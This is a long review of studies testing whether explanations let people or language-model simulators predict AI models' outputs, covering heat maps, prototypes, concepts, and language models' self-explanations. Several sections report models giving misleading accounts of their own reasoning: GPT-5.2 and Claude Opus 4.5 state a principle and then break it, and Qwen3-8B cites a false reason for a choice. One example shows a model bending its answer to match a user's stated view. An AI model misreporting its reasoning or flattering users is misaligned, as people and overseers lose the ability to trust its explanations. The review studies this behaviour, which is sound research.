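*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 50 people each. Two came from models that use prototypes: ProtoPNet, which adds up its prototype matches, and ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each step whether a prototype is present. The other two came from BagNet, a model that scores small regions of the picture and adds up the scores, and from Grad-CAM.

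In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a prediction with its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the names of the species so that people had to rely on the explanation.

| | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

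Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when these are wrong. The experiment can't establish this, because no group judged predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the names were hidden. People may expect an AI to be right, as they did with the cats and horses. The table does show that people were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones using the explanations, especially with Grad-CAM and ProtoTree.

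BagNet provides an unusually clean test of whether an explanation's exact relation to the model is enough to let people predict the model. It makes a heat map for every class and always predicts the class whose map has the highest total. Participants saw four of these maps and had to say which class the model would choose. They were correct 50% of the time when the model was right about the bird and 30% when it was wrong, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers suggest that the maps with the highest totals look alike to people. With Grad-CAM, the scores were 69% and 54%.

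For the prototype models, participants in the study picked the correct species from four options. The model had classified every photograph correctly, so the correct species was also the model's answer. Participants were not asked to predict that answer, so their scores, 54.5% for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree, measure prediction only indirectly.

For ProtoTree, participants worked through the last two steps of the tree by deciding whether each prototype was present. In a related test, people answered 86.5% of questions about an ordinary decision tree correctly, so the tree format was not the obstacle. The more likely cause is that people and the network judge similarity to the prototypes differently, since the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and ProtoTree's own scores was only 0.06.

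*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the models' similarity values and sorted prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. These choices may have lowered the scores, but the complete explanations would have given people much more to read. The ProtoTree model had 511 decision points, and pilot participants found its full explanation overwhelming. Hase and Bansal's promising result for prototypes, on text and tabular data, came from a simpler display of a single similar case.

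### Whether a faithfulness score can stand in for people

Developers usually evaluate heat maps automatically. A common test, Deletion, removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's score falls. A fast fall suggests that those pixels mattered. If results on such tests tracked how well people predict the model, researchers could skip the human experiment.

Colin and colleagues compared Deletion scores with their participants' results and found a weak relationship in which more faithful methods were, if anything, less useful. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch. Its 166 participants, graduates in information and communication technology, used one of three kinds of map to judge how accurate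 a classifier was. Grad-CAM improved their judgements most, but Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. Some of the scores were associated with people's performance, often in a counterintuitive direction. Satisfaction and trust didn't differ between the maps.

Two other comparisons also found little connection, though neither involves both faithfulness and prediction. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports that automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified pictures together. Kim and colleagues scored Grad-CAM maps by how well the maps picked out the object, and found almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction. A faithful map can still score badly on that test, as a map of the husky classifier would if it highlighted the snow.

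All of these studies compare existing methods, whose maps differ in both appearance and faithfulness. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only how much of the highlighting covered the true cause of the simulated AI's decision.

| Share of highlighting on the true cause | Average prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People scored 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than at 100% (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), and nobody in the lower two groups got more than 75% right. Faithfulness therefore matters to readers when nothing else varies. But raising a method's overlap from 55% to 70% would have given its developer a better score to publish without meaningfully improving users' predictions.

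Many people predicted poorly even with fully correct highlighting, and some may not have known how to read it. When asked what the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting and didn't mention the curve underneath. Every group saw highlighting, so the study shows how much worse people predict when explanations get worse, but not how much better they predict with an explanation than without one.

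Baer and colleagues could set the overlap exactly because they built the data. For a real model, Deletion and similar tests only estimate faithfulness, and they can give conflicting results. A very poor score may be a good reason to reject a map, but a high score is not evidence that people will predict the model better.

### Concepts and features inside networks

Researchers are interested in concepts partly because they are dissatisfied with saliency maps. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 50 people used these maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, which is about chance, and they felt very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is evidence against saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people do better with concept scores.

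Few studies have asked people to predict a model's output from concepts. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes one that used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified each text themselves, then saw how much each concept had contributed to the model's choice and predicted its output. This design has two of the weaknesses that Hase and Bansal tried to avoid. The contributions can reveal the label of the text being tested, and the first round measures how well people classify texts rather than how well they predict the model's output.

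Other evaluations test something easier than prediction. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people saw a concept highlighted in a picture and picked the best match from five candidate explanations. They also named the concepts they recognised. Someone could do both tasks perfectly without knowing how the model uses any of the concepts. *ConSim* (2025) does test prediction, but mainly with a language model in place of human participants.

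Tests of whether people can predict a concept bottleneck model's outputs appear especially scarce. This gap is important because the formal work on inference equivariance relies on a small set of shared concepts to make a model predictable. Users of such a model must still recognise each concept as the network does, and the ProtoTree result suggests they may not.

Researchers have also begun to test people on features from inside networks. They usually extract these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the original network's internal values as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 377 people on features from six vision models. In the main task, participants studied nine pictures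 that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps, then clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new picture.

The median score was 86 for a conventional model trained on labelled pictures and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size, where chance is 50. People can thus learn to anticipate many individual features. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though they clicked least accurately on that model.

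The same researchers found a flaw in an older test, in which people choose which of two pictures activates a feature. They replaced the most informative examples with pictures that revealed almost nothing about the feature. Participants should have dropped to chance (50%), but they still got 60% right for one model and 54% for another, probably by working out what did not activate the feature.

Two smaller studies gave people other tasks involving features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students rated whether features were interpretable, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the 21 initial participants marked their predictions of how strongly a feature would respond to each part of a picture. They did this for two features, one for bare branches and one for water, which took 25 minutes on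 average. The larger models in the 377-person study had 7,680 features each. At that pace, a person would need 1,600 hours to study all the features of one model, before trying to combine them into a prediction of its output.

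## Testing language models' explanations of their own answers

A bank that assesses loans with a language model can ask the model why it rejected an applicant. The model's written account of why it gave an answer is called a self-explanation. Almost anyone can understand a self-explanation, but nothing guarantees that it is true of the model, which is the opposite of the problem with rule lists and sufficient reasons. For example, the self-explanation might give the applicant's debt as the reason for the rejection when the model would have rejected her without the debt.

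Researchers test self-explanations with counterfactual simulation, in which they change the question and check whether the explanation helps predict the model's new answer. In most of these studies, another language model, called a simulator model, makes the prediction instead of a person.

### Pork in Casablanca

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, which contains bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would therefore expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible, but it gave readers a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

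To measure how often this happens, they used a four-step test:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write new questions that the explanation might help with.
3. A reader works out from the explanation how the model would answer each new question, or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The model answers the new questions.

*Precision* is the share of the settled questions on which the model gave the answer the reader expected. *Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of settled questions, so it is higher when the questions are more varied. Neither measure depends on whether the explanation is true. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, and then says that penguins can fly, the penguin answer counts towards precision because the reader would expect it from the explanation, even though the explanation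 is false.

Readers disagreed about how broadly to apply an explanation. For example, some thought an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, while others did not. Chen and colleagues therefore told readers to accept only what the explanation logically implied, using common sense to fill any gaps.

People recruited on Mechanical Turk made the predictions for the first task, which used yes-or-no questions that require several facts. GPT-4 made them for the second, in which a model chose the better of two replies to a post. Precision averaged 80% on the first task and 89% on the second. GPT-4's explanations were about 6 points more precise than GPT-3.5's. Precision did not clearly differ between reasoning given before an answer and explanations given afterwards. People's ratings of how correct and coherent an explanation was barely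 correlated with its precision (about 0.02), so training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

The 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline, and it leaves out the questions the explanations didn't settle, about 41% of the total. A reader who tossed a coin for those would have got about 67% right overall. The explanations clearly influenced predictions, though. When Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

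### Predicting a summary

Precision is harder to define when a model writes free text. Suppose a model's explanation of a summary is that it includes the names of people and places because they are important. A reader can't predict the model's summary of a new article word for word, but can expect it to include the names in that article.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, let the reader predict a set of possible outputs for a new input. The input counts only if the explanation narrows this set to a small part of everything the model could write. Precision is how often the model's actual output falls inside the set. They estimate it by listing the small pieces of information that the explanation leads a reader to expect and checking whether the output contains them.

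Without the requirement that an explanation narrow down the model's possible outputs, vague explanations would score best. "I tried to be clear and helpful" is consistent with almost any summary, so predictions based on it would nearly always be right but useless to the reader. With this requirement, though, someone has to decide how much narrowing is enough, a choice that doesn't arise with yes-or-no answers.

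### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues added the baseline that was missing in 2023. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all older than the leading models at the end of 2026. The questions came from seven datasets. Six contained short descriptions of people, and the models had to say, for example, whether a patient had diabetes or whether an employee would soon leave the company. The seventh contained dilemmas about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing one of two groups.

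Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five simulator models then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without the explanation and then with it. No people made predictions. The test used 1,000 pairs of original and changed questions from each dataset.

For the six datasets about people, the changed version was another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Mayne and colleagues chose existing records to avoid the impossible cases that automatic editing can produce, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

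The table shows the models with the smallest and largest gains, followed by three of the best-known models.

| Model that explained itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |
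| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped simulators predict the models' answers, and the best reduced the simulators' errors by more than a third. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. A model small enough to run on a laptop scored highest.

NSG varied more by subject than by model. Averaged over the 18 models, it was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, several small models' explanations made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

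Some prediction errors were unavoidable because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score for two models by asking them the changed questions many times. A simulator that always predicted the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG with explanations was about 35% for each.

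### The car that swerved

In 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. One of these cases involved GPT-5.2 and two versions of a car dilemma.

| | If the car goes straight | If the car swerves | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Four men die | Four women die | Go straight |
| Changed | Four women die | Four men die | Swerve |

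GPT-5.2's explanation for its first choice was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who applies this principle to the second version will reason that the numbers are still equal and going straight is still the passive option, and will predict that the car goes straight. However, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

A different rule, "save the women", fits both choices, since the four men die each time. The first choice fits either rule, but readers who relied on the explanation would have predicted the second choice wrongly. Two answers, one per version, can't prove that GPT-5.2 was following the other rule. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same dilemma and then also broke its stated principle.

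Mayne and colleagues call such explanations "highly misleading". Their definition requires only that all five simulators were wrong when given the explanation, so it includes cases the simulators would also have got wrong without it. In the questions about income, misleading explanations were about 1.6 times as common as usual when a person's education changed, but no more common than usual when race, sex or age changed, so the example does not show that models generally hide social bias.

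### Another model's explanation helps almost as much

An explanation might improve predictions because it draws on information the model has about its own reasoning, or because any sensible discussion of the case would help. To test which, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
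|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Self-explanations did better for every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to knowledge about themselves that an outside observer lacks. One example shows how this could help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's stressed her low pay, junior position, age and education. In the changed profile, she had been at the company longer and had more education. All five simulators predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Sonnet's.

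Such cases were the exception. Between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model, so most of it can't depend on self-knowledge. Part of the benefit probably comes from correcting a bias in the simulators. When a model's answer had stayed the same, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Adding a condition in which simulators are told only how often answers usually change would show how much of the benefit comes from this correction.

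### Mistakes in ordinary conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of odd behaviour that nobody had deliberately caused. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for anything unexpected. Claude then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

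In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about a short program with a function, randomNum, that takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max" and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. After Claude renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

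The simulators, which were again language models rather than people, read a conversation and one proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by 15 or fewer. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, made these predictions with and without explanations from two Qwen models.

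The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the simulators. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from the investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. After training, the models made confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and these were often wrong. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so relying on these claims was more likely to make their predictions worse.

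A model can also give wrong reasons for a choice in the reasoning it writes before answering. When a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, but none made its predictions more accurate than when it had only the conversation.

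### Quoted sentences and written reasoning

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Hong and Roth have also tested self-explanations on people. For the attributions, they used a method based on SHAP to find the sentence or word that had most influenced the first answer, then put it into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

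| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The same sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, paraphrased by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

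The gains from written reasoning, and most of those from quoted sentences, are larger than any of the 18 models' gains in the study by Mayne and colleagues. But these larger gains may not measure how well GPT-5 mini understood the model, because its prompts included the questions and the first answer but not the passage. An explanation that quoted the passage could therefore supply facts GPT-5 mini needed for the second question. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini guessed 1890. The reasoning for the first question happened to mention that the passage described only an Office of *Western* Medicine, so GPT-5 mini could correctly predict that the model would decline to answer.

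Leaked facts might also explain why paraphrasing removed most of the benefit of quotation. A paraphrase keeps what supports the first answer but tends to drop other details in the sentence, and the second question may be about those details. For Llama 3, the only model on which Hong and Roth checked this, influential sentences helped more than random ones (16.9 points against 4.5), so the attribution method was finding something useful. But Llama 3's written reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini used it to predict the other two models. Hong and Roth accept that most of the benefit of written reasoning comes from information about the task. Showing GPT-5 mini the passage in both conditions would show how much of the benefit remains when it already has that information.

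Written reasoning doesn't have a clear advantage elsewhere. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' final explanations were more useful than their reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the simulators may have had trouble finding the relevant part of the reasoning. In Hong and Roth's study, the reasoning was only about 30 to 36 words long.

### Training a model to explain itself

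If a simulator can score explanations automatically, developers can train models to write explanations that score higher. Hase and Potts (2026) first did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* with cues planted in questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. A simulator model read the reasoning and predicted what the model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

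One test question asked whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user added, "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model (gpt-oss-120b) answered no and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. It still answered no, but a reader could now tell that it would have said yes without the user's comment.

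On one dataset, the share of answer-changing cues that the simulator identified rose from 12% to 87%, and it rarely flagged a cue that had made no difference. When the changed question was instead a related one, such as one asking for the least of something rather than the most, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict, since a simulator without access to the reasoning also improved.

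The skill was narrow in other ways. Training on planted cues didn't improve predictions about related questions, or vice versa. Training also did little for cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. On a general-knowledge test, training didn't help with related questions at all. Hase and Potts suggest that explanations are more useful for tasks that apply a skill than for tasks that test specific facts. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the same model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

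Training models to answer direct questions about themselves generalised better. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and trained them to say whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new conversations, including ones from a different source, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8's performance on the same questions. They also got better at saying whether a planted cue had changed their answer, though their training had not included such cues. For a model trained this way, "Would you have approved her without the debt?" may therefore be a better question than "Why did you reject her?"

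This improvement doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. This suggests that models learn to predict themselves from evidence about their behaviour, as an outside observer would. The result doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because they compared explanations from models without this training.

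### Why explanations helped in one study and not in another

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks are so different. The description of an employee lists 11 features, so a reader learns a lot from an explanation that picks out two of them. In a conversation, the cause could be the name of a variable, the order of a list or almost anything else, and an explanation can easily miss it. Mayne and colleagues also tried two of their models on written questions about social stereotypes. NSG fell from about 35% to 9% for one model and 3% for the other. In that experiment, a language model generated the changed questions, so the type of task may not be the only cause of the drop.

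The choice of changed inputs probably matters too. In another experiment with Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues found that NSG fell as they allowed more features to differ from the original. An explanation of one decision is most useful for very similar cases. Karvonen and colleagues also used small edits, but only for behaviour that the investigating model had not expected, where a reasonable-sounding explanation is especially likely to be wrong. Their results are therefore more relevant to someone investigating a strange mistake, while those of Mayne and colleagues are more relevant to someone asking about a routine decision.

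Stronger predictors benefit less from explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 points, while the two stronger ones gained about 5. The stronger simulators had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because their NSG was also lower, at about 23% compared with 33% to 36%. The choice of predictor can also affect other results. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5 mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from quoting Llama 3's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9.

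The strength of the simulators could explain why trained explanations helped weak ones and hurt strong ones, but not why untrained explanations failed in realistic conversations, since those didn't help weak simulators either. The type of task and the choice of changed inputs are more likely reasons for that failure. To separate these two effects, researchers could have the same simulators predict one model's loan decisions and its behaviour in conversations, using both surprising and routine cases of each.

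## Whether a language model can replace human participants

Most recent results on self-explanations come from simulator models, so they are evidence about people only if people would have responded similarly.

Researchers use simulators mainly because human participants are expensive. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) checked a simulator against ten people, who together spent 400 hours answering 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes per prompt. *ConSim* covered 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o mini for about $7. At that price, a developer can test hundreds of versions of an explanation method and keep the best. Simulator experiments are also easier to repeat, at least when anyone can download the model. A model that a company offers only online may change between experiments.

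### What has to carry over to people

A simulator doesn't have to score the same as people to be useful. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare it to a badly calibrated thermometer, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Let H be people's average score with an explanation and ε the simulator's error, meaning its own score minus H. The simulator is certain to put explanations *i* and *j* in the same order as people do if

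|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |Hᵢ − Hⱼ|.

Suppose that people predict a bank's decisions correctly 70% of the time with its rule and 60% with SHAP scores, while a simulator gets 95% and 90%. The simulator's errors of 25 and 30 points differ by 5 points, less than the 10-point gap between people's scores, so it still ranks the two explanations correctly. But if people had scored 62% and 60%, the same errors would give the simulator 87% and 90%, and its ranking would be wrong. Simulators are therefore most reliable for ranking explanations when the explanations differ greatly in how much they help people, which nobody knows before testing people.

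Even in the first case, the simulator shows a 5-point advantage when the true advantage is 10. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two explanations, but the claim that an explanation lets people predict a model also depends on the size of the gain. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tests whether replacing participants with language models leads to the same conclusions. In an experiment on judging news headlines, some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects.

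### Training a program on what participants would see

The first of these methods, SimEvals, did not use language models. Chen, Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). Researchers train a small machine-learning program, the "agent", on the information that a participant would see, along with correct answers, and then test it on new questions. When they compare two explanations this way, the explanation the agent does better with contains more usable information.

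They compared agents with people on three tasks. One task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature rose. Another was to decide whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age of 38 replaced the real ages of some high earners. For each of these tasks, they recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition.

| Explanation | Effect of a feature: agent | Effect of a feature: people | Faulty data: agent | Faulty data: people |
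|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Sum of separate curves (GAM) | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents identified the explanations that helped people most, which were different for each task. The sign of a feature's weight in LIME's formula indicates whether raising that feature would raise the output, which a SHAP score doesn't reliably show.

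The agents were much worse at predicting how well people would do. With LIME, the agent was almost perfect on the first task, but people got nearly a third of the answers wrong. People with SHAP scores did worse than the 50% expected from guessing (95% interval 35% to 48%), perhaps because some thought a positive score meant that raising the feature would raise the output. This is uncertain, because their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people given no explanation. An agent would be unlikely to keep misreading the scores this way, because it learns how to use them from the correct answers.

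The third task was forward simulation, for which Chen, Johnson and colleagues took the human results from Hase and Bansal's study. Agents and people both did best with LIME, then Anchor, then no explanation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the agents and people were tested differently. The agent saw the LIME explanation of the case it had to predict, so it could learn to add up the weights, and it scored 94.2% after 16 training examples. Hase and Bansal hid explanations during their forward test to prevent this. The human figures also combine results from forward and counterfactual tests.

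### A benchmark on which explanations made no difference

*ALMANACS*, which has since been revised, uses a language model as the simulator. It consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas and hiring. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a simulator can't succeed just by knowing the subject. Each topic has 15 templates with five blanks each, and some of the phrases that fill the blanks appear only in the test.

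Mills and colleagues used the benchmark on two small language models. For each test question, they gave GPT-4 the ten most similar training questions and the small model's answers, with or without explanations of those answers. GPT-4 then predicted the probability that the small model would answer yes to the test question. The test question never came with an explanation, so no explanation could give away the small model's answer to it.

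The error was the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 0 is perfect. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With four kinds of explanation, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so none reliably helped. Some had larger effects on single topics. Showing a similar question with a different answer reduced the error for one model from 0.19 to 0.15 on questions about flattery. The other model's own explanations increased the error from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about situational awareness.

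A result like this could mean either that the explanations contained nothing useful or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. To find out which, Mills and colleagues built an artificial model from a weighted sum, so that they could write true explanations of it. A vague description of which phrases mattered cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the actual weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation. However, it had much more room to improve here, because its error without an explanation was higher than the 0.41 it would have gotten by always predicting the average answer.

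Mills and colleagues also had people make predictions for part of the benchmark. Overall, the intervals with and without explanations overlapped for both people and GPT-4, so no explanation clearly helped either. This is weak evidence that people and GPT-4 respond alike, since two tests can miss an effect for different reasons. On the hiring questions, the models' own explanations and lists of influential words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic, whatever the explanation. Mills and colleagues therefore think the benchmark is more likely to miss an explanation that helps people than to pass one that doesn't.

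### When the simulator does the task itself

*ConSim* tests concept-based explanations of models that classify texts, for example by the profession of the person in a short biography. The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each profession. It may also see examples with the model's outputs, and then predicts the outputs for new texts, which come without explanations.

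Three simulators, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, ranked the methods for finding concepts in nearly the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on one simulator. But nobody compared it with a ranking from people, and the paper acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar one. Its main evidence that simulators can stand in for people is *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one user study with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some matched people more closely than others.

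The three simulators may also agree because they make the same mistake. When GPT-4o mini was given the real profession names, explanations made no clear difference, apparently because it chose a profession from the biography alone. The names were therefore replaced with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then helped.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) returned to both versions of the test. With real names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets without seeing any examples or explanations. The model was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. A simulator that scored 70% must have shared at least 40% of the model's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

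The content of the explanations mattered surprisingly little. To explain "dentist", one method listed words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Average scores on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons were 71.2% with either method. Telling the simulator to imitate the model generally lowered its scores. Explanations made the clearest difference on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator couldn't rely as much on its own judgement.

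Hiding the class names caused a different problem. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless explanation that gave each class's real name as its only concept. From it, the simulator could learn that "Class_0" meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the model recognises surgeons, yet this explanation scored higher than every real method. A high score in this version of the test may therefore mean only that an explanation reveals the hidden labels. These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at sorting the texts on their own.

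People can take the same shortcut, as they probably did with reviews of chocolate bars. But a simulator and a person who both ignore the explanation may not be equally good at the task, so an explanation could improve one's performance much more than the other's.

### The same questions for people and for simulators

Hong and Roth tested self-explanations on both kinds of predictor. They asked three language models yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The simulators, which they call judges, were GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. They performed counterfactual simulation first without the model's explanation and then with it.

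They wrote the changed questions in seven ways. Three sets came from language models, which had to write a question whose answer they could confidently guess from the first one. The other four used ideas from the study of conversation:

- Adding one or two relevant facts to the question.
- Replacing a key term with a synonym or a broader term.
- Making a word such as "all" or "usually" stronger or weaker, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
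- Reversing an assumption. One question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The changed version asked the same but supposed that someone had altered them to the size, shape and weight of pins.

On average, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The accuracy of 28 volunteers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

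People gave 700 answers in each round, so the 2-point gain is 14 more correct answers. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 7 points, which isn't enough to establish that the explanations helped. The true interval could be wider because each person gave many answers, or narrower because people answered the same questions in both rounds. Accounting for the repeated questions would require knowing how many answers changed in each direction. Even a clear gain could have come from practice, since no group repeated the questions without explanations.

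The judges' averages cover three models and many more questions, while people saw only 50 of the original questions, with GPT-4's answers and explanations. The difference in models doesn't account for the gap, because the judges' average gains are still about 30 and 17 points when we count only GPT-4's explanations.

### Judges that could decline to answer

A difference in scoring accounts for more of it. The judges could say that they were unable to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no every time. The table shows the results when the judges read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4 had written the changed questions.

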